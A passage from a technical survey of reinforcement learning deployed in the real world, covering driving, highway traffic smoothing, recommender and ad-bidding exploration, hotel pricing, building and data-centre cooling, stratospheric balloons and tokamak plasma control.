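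It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controls one car, surrounded by recorded and rule-based traffic, with one that also controls up to ten of the other vehicles. Their average scores over six tests were similar, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Self-play could still have an advantage at larger scale, since ten vehicles is far fewer than GIGAFLOW's 150. But copying GIGAFLOW's general approach may not reproduce its results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to do so, with the long-term aim of deploying a car in the Estonian city of Tartu. The models performed worse than GIGAFLOW, though the team had also made major changes to the training.

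Perception is a separate difficulty because GIGAFLOW gives its network the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, while a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Training directly on images is much slower, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a variant of DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and an expert policy supplies the action it should have taken. A further round of training then adapts the network to real-world images. The resulting policy did well on benchmarks built from real observations. These benchmarks are closer to real driving than GIGAFLOW's tests, but they still can't show how other drivers would respond to the car.

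### One hundred cars on a highway

The CIRCLES project tested a learned policy in public traffic by limiting it to speed control. In dense traffic, one driver's braking can grow into a wave that makes cars far behind stop and start for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and changes speed gently can absorb part of the wave. In November 2022, the project ran learned speed controllers in 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

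In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) did all their trial and error in a one-lane simulator before using the controller on a highway. In the simulator, a lead car repeated a drive recorded on that highway, and the learner followed it with 24 simulated human drivers behind. They also describe, unusually frankly, the rewards that failed.

| Version | Main change to the reward | Behaviour in simulation |
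|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges for the car's own fuel and for hard acceleration | Crashed to avoid further charges and left very large gaps |
| 2 | Adds a point per step and a charge for gaps outside set limits | Still crashed, and saved no fuel for traffic as a whole |
| 3 | Charges for the fuel of the whole group of cars | Stopped crashing but kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Adds a small charge for the size of the gap | Kept reasonable gaps |
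| 5 (deployed) | Replaces that charge with one for departing from a recommended speed | Kept reasonable gaps |

A simple calculation reproduces the first failure. If the learner loses 1 point per step and a trip takes 300 steps, completing the trip returns −300, while crashing at step 10 returns −10. The third version also gave the learner a longer horizon and more information about the car ahead, so the reward change may not be the only reason the crashes stopped.

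The deployed reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃Ē − c₄I.

Here a is the car's acceleration and v its speed. The recommended speed v* came from a central server that used live traffic data. Ē is the average fuel use of the car and those behind it, and I is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ weight the penalties.

On the road, the network could only change the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary cruise control, which still handled the braking and following. The network did not receive the distance to the car ahead. Additional software kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. Every car also had a human driver. These limits reduced what the controller could achieve but made it possible to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few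 specially adapted ones.

The simulated fuel savings depended heavily on the traffic. With 4% of cars under its control, the final controller improved fuel economy by about 3% in a bottleneck and by 21% to 30% in a scenario with a strong wave, but made no difference in free-flowing traffic. In another simulation based on congested traffic on Interstate 24, the improvement was 9.1%.

The CIRCLES Consortium estimated savings of 10% or more, and the project had hoped to demonstrate them in real traffic. The test couldn't establish a figure, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and conditions vary too much from day to day for a simple comparison. There were also disruptions during the test. Bad weather stopped the main fleet on Tuesday, and the server that recommended speeds failed for part of Wednesday and much of Thursday. Friday was the only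 day all 100 cars ran with the server problem fixed.

Jang and colleagues used 276 roadside cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. On Friday, in the slower traffic, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. This suggests that the controlled cars smoothed traffic, although they may also have been driving where the waves were already weaker.

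The evidence on fuel is less convincing. Vehicles close behind a controlled car burned less fuel per hour, according to a model based on their speed and acceleration, but they were also driving more slowly, so they may not have used less fuel per mile. For example, a car that burns 2 gallons an hour at 60 mph travels 30 miles per gallon, while one that burns 1.8 gallons an hour at 50 mph travels only about 28.

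### Research results and commercial vehicles

None of these projects shows that reinforcement learning drives a car that people can buy or hire. Waymo operates driverless taxis, but Lu and colleagues tested their policy only in simulation and do not say that the taxis use it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they make no claim about performance in the physical world. Wayve's trial used a real car, but at walking or jogging speed on a private road. CIRCLES was a one-week experiment with modified vehicles.

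A company could also use reinforcement learning without letting a learned policy drive. For example, GIGAFLOW's agents can serve as traffic in a simulator where engineers test a conventional driving system. A company's statement that it "uses reinforcement learning" is therefore weak evidence unless the company also explains what the learned policy controls in the vehicle and how the vehicle performs without it.

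## Exploring with live users and live auctions

A poor recommendation or a slightly wrong bid injures nobody, so companies can let a learner explore on real customers. But a random choice is on average worse than the system's best guess, and the benefit comes later, when a model trained on the results makes better choices.

Suppose a news site shows one article to each of its million daily visitors, and the best article it has found so far gets clicks from 5% of them. If the site shows 1% of visitors a new article whose click rate is 2%, those 10,000 visits bring 200 clicks instead of 500, and the site loses 0.6% of the day's clicks. If the new article's rate is 6%, the site can start showing it to everyone and gain about 10,000 clicks a day.

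### Importance weights

To learn from these trials, engineers need the old policy's propensities. Let β(a) be the propensity of article a, or the probability that the old policy shows it, π(a) the probability that a new policy would show it, and r(a) the article's average reward. The new policy's average reward is

Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ β(a) · [π(a) / β(a)] · r(a).

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's choices, with each reward multiplied by the importance weight π(a)/β(a). Engineers can therefore estimate how a new policy would perform by averaging the weighted rewards in the old policy's log. In practice, both probabilities also depend on the visitor.

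Suppose the old policy shows article A with probability 0.75 and article B with probability 0.25, and the new policy would show them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Visit | Article | Propensity β | New probability π | Weight π/β | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
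| 4 | B | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The old policy got 2 clicks in 4 visits, or 0.5 per visit. The estimate for the new policy is (0.4 + 2.8)/4 = 0.8. If the fourth visitor had not clicked, the estimate would have been 0.1. Real logs have millions of rows, but a few with very large weights can still dominate the estimate.

Weighting can't estimate the value of an action that the old policy never tried. If the new policy always shows a third article, C, it gives A and B a probability of zero, so every weight in the table is zero. The estimate is zero clicks, however good C is, and more data from the same old policy won't change it. A model could guess C's click rate from similar articles, but the log has no data on C to check the guess against. If the old policy had shown C on 1% of visits, a million visits would include about 10,000 trials of it.

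### Microsoft's news service

Microsoft uses this approach on its news site, MSN. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes how MSN's servers use a system called the Decision Service to order the homepage's articles when a user requests the page. This is a bandit deployment, so the service does not account for how today's articles might affect later visits.

Microsoft researchers introduced the service in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which divides the work into a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. One aim was to prevent mistakes in data collection. For example, if an editor replaces an article after the system has logged its choice, any click is logged under an article the reader never saw.

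Microsoft reports that the service increased MSN's click-through rate by 26% on average. On the entertainment site Complex.com, it ran for more than two years and got 30% more clicks than the editors' ranking. A two-week deployment for promotions on the Xbox home screen gained 60% over random choice, which is easy to beat. Skype used the service to adjust how long calls buffer incoming audio, and a measure of poor call quality improved by only 1.5%.

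The percentage gains at YouTube and Meta are much smaller, probably because their existing systems were already highly tuned.

### How YouTube corrects for earlier recommendations

YouTube's recommender has to choose from millions of videos, and its logs come from several systems that choose videos differently. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that supplies one of several shortlists to a separate ranking model. The policy's reward is based on user activity, an imperfect proxy for satisfaction, and its return covers the next 4 to 10 hours.

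A learner that doesn't correct for how earlier systems chose items tends to copy them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items, where item i has a reward of i. The old policy favours the worst items, choosing item i with probability (11 − i)/55. Without a correction, training converges to a policy that chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability. The best item then gets a probability of 10/220, or about 4.5%, while items 5 and 6 get 13.6% each. When importance weights correct for the old policy's choices, the learner converges on the best item.

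The full correction for a sequence also accounts for later choices by multiplying many ratios together. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice, which introduces some bias but makes training much steadier. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead uses ratios from several steps.

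YouTube could not log the propensities directly, because the team did not control many of the systems and some of them always made the same choice in the same situation. Instead, it trains a second part of the network to predict which video the mixture of systems would show each user. This makes even fixed choices usable, because if one system always shows a user video X and another always shows video Y, the mixture behaves as if it chose between them at random.

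### An extra factor for several videos

The standard correction suits a policy that recommends one video. It keeps raising the probability of the best video until the others have almost none, even if the second-best is nearly as good. A page that shows several videos should include both.

Suppose the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates. A video with probability π on each draw appears in the final set with probability

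1 − (1 − π)ᴷ.

YouTube trains the policy to improve this probability instead of π. By the chain rule, each update is multiplied by the rate at which the probability of appearing changes with π:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹.

With K = 16, the factor takes these values:

| Video | Probability per draw, π | Probability of appearing | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| Fairly common | 0.05 | 56% | 7.4 |
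| Very common | 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

For the very common video, the factor is 16 × 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.08. The video will almost certainly appear, so raising its probability further achieves little, and the small factor leaves more probability for other videos. A good but rare video gets updates almost 16 times as large as under the standard correction.

This derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video in the set and that a video's value doesn't depend on the other videos in the set. Neither assumption is quite true. For instance, two videos about the same football match are probably worth less when shown together than when shown separately.

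### The live tests at YouTube

YouTube's system explores within a large group of videos that have high probabilities under the current policy. It recommends the few most probable ones and draws the rest at random from the group, favouring the more probable. YouTube ruled out showing completely random videos because some would be inappropriate. Limiting the choice to this group makes a very bad recommendation less likely, but the policy never shows videos outside it.

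In a first test, the added randomness caused no statistically significant change in watch time. Both versions used the same trained model, so the test measured only the immediate effect of exploration.

To measure the benefit of exploration, Chen and colleagues split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups received recommendations without randomness, and the third received partly random ones. One model learned from the first and second groups, and the other from the first and third, so both had the same amount of data. Watch time was 0.07% higher with the model that learned from the third group.

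| Change tested | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random recommendations for 5% of users, used in training | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Extra factor for several videos, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Higher cap on importance weights | −0.52% | – |

Importance weights nearly tripled the share of the policy's suggestions that came from outside the old model's top ranks. Watch time did not rise significantly until the team added the extra factor. Removing that factor by setting K back to 1 reduced watch time by 0.66%.

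The last row concerns rare videos that happen to do well. If the new policy gives a video a probability of 10% but the old systems showed it with a probability of 0.1%, its weight is 100, and one lucky view counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. YouTube normally caps weights at e³, or about 20. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. A cap biases the estimate, but here the bias did less harm than giving a few unusual views so much weight.

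The gains in the table cannot simply be summed, because each successful version became the baseline for later tests. Rawat also points out that none of the tests varied the discount factor. The tests show the value of correcting the data and of recommending a better mixture, but not whether planning hours ahead helped.

### Random bids at Meta

At Meta, exploration puts advertisers' money at risk. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, describe a bidding formula that sets a bid for each campaign every minute. They warn that, at some companies' scale, even a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta therefore collected data by adding a little noise to its existing formula, then trained on the logs alone, without letting a partly trained policy bid.

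The noisy bid was

bid = formula's bid × (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The noise is proportional to the bid because suitable bids can differ by several orders of magnitude. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 10 cents would overwhelm a 10-cent bid but barely change a $100 one. With proportional noise, the standard deviations are half a cent and $5, so the learner sees what happens when it bids about 5% more or less in both cases.

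This noise reduced performance by about 0.5% during two weeks of data collection on a small share of traffic. Korenkevych and colleagues considered this close to the most they could accept. Near the best bid, losses typically grow with the square of the error, so doubling the noise might have reduced performance by about 2%. Meta also limited ε to between −0.5 and 0.5, although a normal draw would almost never reach those limits, which are ten standard deviations from the mean.

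The logs covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. A neural network trained on them learned to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from making bid a in state s. Training then adjusted the couple of dozen numbers in the bidding formula so that it produced bids with higher estimates. Meta deployed the adjusted formula and discarded the network.

### Conservative training on the logs

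As with Facebook's notifications, a network trained only on logs can overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in them. Without live trials to correct the error, the policy moves towards the bids whose value the network overestimates most.

Conservative Q-learning reduces this danger by adding a penalty to the network's ordinary prediction error:

penalty = α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q for bids the old policy would make ].

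The sum covers a range of possible bids, and α sets how cautious the training is. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the range, so the penalty is large when some untried bid looks much better than the usual ones. Suppose there are only two bids, a usual one estimated at 2 and an untried one estimated at 5. Before multiplying by α, the penalty is log(e² + e⁵) − 2 = 3.05. If the untried bid's estimate falls to 1, the penalty is only 0.31. An untried bid can get a high estimate only if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

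Meta limited the range to bids within 50% of the existing formula's bid to avoid wasting computation on bids it would never make. It tuned α in a simulator. With small values, performance changed abruptly during training, while with α = 1 the policy barely moved from the original. With α = 0.1, the policy improved steadily and stayed more than 0.5% ahead after 400,000 training steps. The simulator also helped Meta decide when to stop training, because the company could not test every intermediate version live.

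On real traffic, the gain was about a third as large. A one-week test before launch showed an improvement of 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). A second test after launch, which put some traffic back on the old formula, showed an improvement of 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). Each test covered about 50 billion advert impressions.

Even a gain of 0.16% can quickly make up for the loss from exploration. Meta does not say what share of its traffic had noisy bids, but if it was 5%, a loss of 0.5% on that traffic for 14 days would equal 0.35% of one day's performance. A gain of 0.16% on all traffic would recover that in just over two days. The percentages would be the same for a smaller company, but it would have far less data and might not be able to detect such a gain.

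The caution also limits what the system can find. Korenkevych and colleagues say that offline training improves a policy reliably only when the new policy stays fairly close to the original. The fixed formula is another limit, because the system can find only strategies that the formula can express by changing its parameters.

### Discounts at five Shanghai hotels

A hotel has far fewer decisions to learn from than an advertising platform. *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports field experiments at China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain. According to Rawat, the learner chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% for each of ten periods before the night of the stay. Another program then divided the rooms among five rate classes without exceeding that average.

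The learner's state consisted only of the booking period and the revenue per room sold so far, rounded to one of 11 levels. The learner therefore needed 10 × 11 × 3 = 330 value estimates, which managers could inspect in a table. It started with estimates from three months of past reservations and updated them every day with the revenue that followed each discount.

The learner usually chose the discount with the highest estimate. With a probability of 0.1, it chose at random from the discounts within one step of the current best. This avoids large price changes, but it can also keep the learner from finding a better discount. Suppose discounts of 10%, 20% and 30% would bring in 100, 95 and 110 yuan per room. A learner that starts at 10% can try 20% but not 30%. It will find 20% worse and return to 10%, so it may never discover that 30% is best.

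The chain chose five hotels at random from ten candidates and ran the system from March to June 2015. It could not compare policies by charging guests different prices at the same time, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control, comparing each hotel with a weighted combination of other Shanghai hotels drawn from a pool of 271.

Revenue per available room, which counts empty rooms as well as sold ones, rose by 11.8% on average (p = 0.009). Room rates rose by 5.9% and occupancy by 5.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain grew during the pilot, and the chain later adopted the system.

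This gain is much larger than YouTube's or Meta's, but it comes from only five hotels over about four months. The pilot also changed the whole pricing process, so it does not show how much of the gain came from exploration. A comparison with a version that never tried random discounts would have helped measure exploration's share.

### Why short experiments miss the benefit

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one. This works badly for exploration because the harm to the test group is immediate, while much of the benefit comes later and reaches both groups. If exploration uncovers a good video, the old system can recommend it too. Both systems also usually train on the same data, and a test on a few percent of users adds too little exploration to change the model much.

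Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, designed experiments to avoid these problems on a short-video platform with billions of users. In one, they split both the users and the videos into groups. Each group of users saw only its own group of videos, so a discovery in one group could not help the other.

The share of users in the experiment has to match the share of videos. Suppose that full deployment would give each new video 200 exploratory views. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get only 10 views, which might be too few to reveal a hit. Limiting those users to 5% of the catalogue would bring each video in it back to 200.

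The exploring system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it had to compete normally. Su and colleagues counted only the interactions after that point, so the extra exposure did not inflate the results.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
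| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration increased the number of major hits by about half, and it also increased the number of modest successes. The weekly advantage grew over time. Su and colleagues attribute this growth to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience. A test of a few days would have missed much of the creators' response.

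A larger number of successful videos may not make users happier, so Su and colleagues tested the link by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. They used a model of survey answers to predict how many people had a satisfying experience each day. That number fell, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence that a larger selection helps, because removing established videos could do more harm than adding new ones does good. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows.

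In a more direct test of the effect of training data, the researchers trained one model only on logs from an exploring system and another only on logs from the ordinary system. They then served both without exploration, so exploration did not directly worsen either group's experience. The model trained on exploratory data led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. YouTube's earlier comparison of the same kind lasted only days, so its 0.07% gain may understate the long-term value of exploratory data.

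### Exploring where the model is uncertain

Su and colleagues also tested a form of Thompson sampling that explores without reserving places for new videos. It ranks videos by randomly drawn scores. A neural network summarises each combination of user and video as a list of 128 numbers, and a simpler linear model estimates how uncertain the score is. With only one type of video, the variance of its estimated score after n views would be σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of a single view. The standard deviation would therefore be ten times as large after 100 views as after 10,000. Less familiar types get more varied scores, which gives them more chances to reach the top.

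The uncertainty estimates were sensible on the real platform. They were higher for newer videos and for less popular ones, and had almost no relation to how active the user was.

In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, positive interactions with videos less than a day old rose by about 1.4%, users engaged with 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. When the researchers divided videos as well as users between groups, the number of videos with more than 1,000 positive interactions in a week rose by 5.66%, about a tenth of the increase from reserved places. The experiments differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a company can improve satisfaction within weeks by exploring gently, or find many more popular videos by giving unfamiliar ones more of its page.

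## Exploring where mistakes can damage equipment

A single bad action may permanently damage a cooling plant or a fusion machine, and the owner usually has no spare. A video platform, by contrast, loses little by showing a million people a slightly worse video. Engineers therefore have the learner first get its experience from logs or a simulator, where mistakes damage nothing. On the real equipment, software removes every action predicted to violate a limit, and the learner chooses from the rest. If no action is left, control returns to whatever ran the equipment before.

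### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind and Google tested with the building-systems company Trane. BCOOLER runs a chiller plant, which supplies cold water for cooling the air in a large building. Fixed rules normally decide which machines run and set a target for each, such as a water temperature. BCOOLER took over most of those decisions, while the machines' own controllers still tracked the targets.

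Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes. On that reward alone, the best policy would be to switch everything off, so BCOOLER also has limits to protect comfort and safety. Fifty-nine limits apply to the settings themselves, so software can check them before acting. Another 24 apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water, which BCOOLER has to predict. Small violations of these 24 are tolerable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how bad one would be, so they kept the limits out of the reward.

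The predictions come from ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach. The networks tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data, so BCOOLER uses the standard deviation of their predictions as a safety margin. For an upper limit u, it keeps an action only if

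μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction for the reading, σ is the standard deviation, and α, which sets the caution, is 1.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.0 °C and BCOOLER is comparing four actions, though in practice it compares about 100,000. If three networks predict peak temperatures of 6.4, 6.8 and 7.2 °C for action A, the mean is 6.8 °C and the standard deviation is 0.4 °C.

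| Action | Peak temperature, mean + margin (°C) | Allowed? | Power, mean ± standard deviation (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 + 0.4 = 7.2 | No | 380 ± 10 |
| B | 6.6 + 0.2 = 6.8 | Yes | 410 ± 10 |
| C | 6.4 + 0.3 = 6.7 | Yes | 405 ± 25 |
| D | 6.0 + 0.1 = 6.1 | Yes | 450 ± 5 |

Action A would use the least power, and its average prediction is within the limit, but it doesn't qualify once the margin is included. On 95% of steps, BCOOLER adds the standard deviation to each action's predicted power and chooses the lowest total, which is B at 420 kW (C comes to 430). On the other 5%, it explores by subtracting the standard deviation instead, which gives C the lowest value at 380 kW, and then choosing randomly among the allowed actions, with a preference for lower values. About 14 of the 288 decisions in a day are exploratory. If the limit were 6.0 °C, no action would qualify and the plant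 would revert to its original rules.

The margin protects the plant only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong, and early in the project the networks could all make the same mistake. The logs covered less than a year of operation under fixed rules, which had kept many settings constant. The networks learned to predict energy use well from the other measurements, and their predictions often did not depend on the settings at all. Such a network is useless for choosing an action, even though its prediction error is low.

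Luo and colleagues caught this by testing the networks on a few dozen relationships known to engineers, such as the energy wasted by running a second chiller when the building needs little cooling. They cut the number of inputs so that the networks had to use the settings. Logs from the old rules were a safe way to start but could not replace exploration on the real plant, so the team eventually trained only on data that BCOOLER itself had generated, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

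Hand-written rules still chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. The limits needed repeated correction. Building managers can easily say whether a given situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write out every limit in advance, and some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left no permitted action. When that happened, or when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, the old rules took over until someone at Trane switched BCOOLER back on.

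### Two three-month tests

The two test sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the old rules ran on alternate days for about three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept readings within their limits about as often as the old rules did, though neither always succeeded.

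This is good evidence for the two plants in those months, and the old rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them before the test. The saving may not hold all year, since both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons. BCOOLER did best when the weather was cool and demand was low, probably because machines running near full capacity leave few choices. If it saved 15% in cool hours and 3% in hot ones, for example, the average saving would be 11.4% in a season with 70% cool hours but only 5.4% in a summer with 20%.

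BCOOLER also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one, which measured compliance with a 45 °F limit. BCOOLER set that chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer showed 45 °F, which saved energy without breaking the limit. But if the main thermometer had instead read 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water at 47 °F while every limit appeared to be met.

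### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres are the most famous case of machine learning in cooling. There is little public evidence that they used reinforcement learning, though people often cite them as a success for it. In 2016, DeepMind reported a 40% cut in cooling energy at one live site. Neural networks trained on logs predicted the building's energy efficiency, as well as its temperature and pressure over the next hour, and staff carried out the resulting recommendations. The published evidence was a graph of one typical day with the recommendations switched on and then off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

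By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that its savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. These savings are measured against the sites' efficiency before the software took control, a weaker comparison than BCOOLER's daily alternation because other things may also have changed. The protections resemble BCOOLER's. The software discards low-confidence actions, the local control system rechecks each instruction, and operators can return to the old rules at any time.

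Gamble and Gao never mention reinforcement learning. They describe networks that predict the effect of each possible action and a program that picks the best one. That description fits predictive control equally well, an older method that plans with a model of the plant, so Rawat does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, some of whom also worked at DeepMind, say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to Google's. BCOOLER also predicts and then searches, but it retrains every day on the results of its own choices, some of which it makes deliberately to explore. Google has not published enough to show whether its system did the same, so "probably reinforcement learning" is a fair description.

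Predictive control has worked well at Google. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes a controller that learned a simple linear model of a data centre by making small, safe random changes to fans and valves. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that the controller cut costs by 17.9% and describes this result as rigorously documented.

Two other data-centre projects clearly do use reinforcement learning. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less energy for supply fans and 4% less water at one pilot region, with a policy trained in a physics simulator. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained only on logs and then controlled the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre. The main terms of their reward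 are

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

where f is a fan's speed, T is the temperature at a sensor in the cold aisle between server racks, ρ is the temperature limit, and r₀, β₁ and β₂ are constants. Smaller terms cover the use of cold water and the temperature of the air leaving each unit.

The cube reflects how a fan's power use rises with its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 times the energy, so the reward favours running more fans at lower speeds. Google's operators reported learning a similar lesson from the 2016 recommendations. The temperature penalty rises smoothly, from 0.13 at two degrees below the limit to 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The learner could still choose to exceed the limit and take the penalty, whereas BCOOLER removes such actions before choosing.

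Over 2,000 hours of tests, Zhan and colleagues saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy and broke no limits. They compared their method with other methods mainly on a small test rig with 22 servers, because a weak method might cause failures that a commercial data centre can't tolerate.

### Balloons trained in varied winds

A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. The usual remedy is randomised simulation, in which engineers vary the uncertain features from one episode to the next so that the policy has to work across that variation.

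Suppose a bold setting earns a reward of 10 if a machine responds as modelled or more weakly, but −50 if it responds 20% more strongly. A cautious setting earns 7 in all three cases. A learner trained only in a simulator of the machine as modelled picks the bold setting. If training includes all three cases equally often, the bold setting averages −10 and the learner picks the cautious one. This training offers no protection against a machine that responds 40% more strongly, since no episode included one.

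Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon can steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing the right way, and both the forecasts and its own wind measurements are incomplete. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to keep a balloon within 50 km of a ground station. Each step inside that range earned 1 point. Just outside, the reward fell to 0.4, and it halved with every further 100 km, so a balloon 150 km away earned 0.2 and could still earn more by moving closer. Using power to descend slightly reduced the reward.

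The simulator combined historical winds with random disturbances, so the forecast the controller received was usually somewhat wrong, as it would be in flight. In many episodes, a separate program periodically took over and sent the balloon to random altitudes, where the controller encountered winds it would not have looked for. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller stayed in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's hand-designed controller.

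According to Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the company later used the learned controller across its fleet. The controller's operating record is short because Loon closed in 2021, after what Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* calls years of costly development. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) introduced a public simulator that lets other researchers attempt the same task.

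### Shaping plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to keep plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, away from its walls. If control fails, the plasma can hit a wall and damage it. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) trained policies for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A single network set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, replacing the separate controllers that engineers normally have to design for each plasma shape.

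The reward combined scores for how closely the plasma's current, position and shape matched their targets. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if the plasma or the coils went beyond set limits. The researchers also used rewards and early endings to keep the policy away from conditions the simulator was known to model badly. They varied plasma properties that are hard to know in advance, such as electrical resistance. All exploration took place in simulation, and the network did not learn during the real experiments.

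In each experiment, TCV's usual controller created the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy. The learned policies held several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the machine at once. These experiments lasted only seconds, so they provide little evidence about how the policies would perform in a power plant that has to run for months. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation.

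Work since 2025 has covered other phases of operation. Shutting a plasma down is risky and hard to simulate from physics alone. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, trained a model on 311 earlier experiments, only five of them in the high-performance range that matters for reactors. They used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns that stayed within safe limits across many plausible versions of the model. On the real machine, the plasma had less current and energy left when it ended, which reduces the potential damage. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a tokamak called SPARC. One aim of the partnership is to develop learned control strategies in simulation before SPARC runs.

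Robots are also commonly trained in simulation and then deployed without further learning. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the more mature real-world successes often followed this pattern. The approach works particularly well for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly easy to simulate, and less well for varied tasks such as picking up and placing assorted objects.

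### A factory heating system

A simulator that looks accurate is sometimes not enough. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity, and a heat store. Ideally, the controller would run the gas units when electricity is expensive and store the heat for later.

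The engineers calibrated their simulator with measurements from the real system. Over a two-day check, its electricity and gas totals were within about 6% of the measured values. The learned controller clearly beat the existing rules on cost in the simulator, but not in the factory.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Factory: rules | Factory: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
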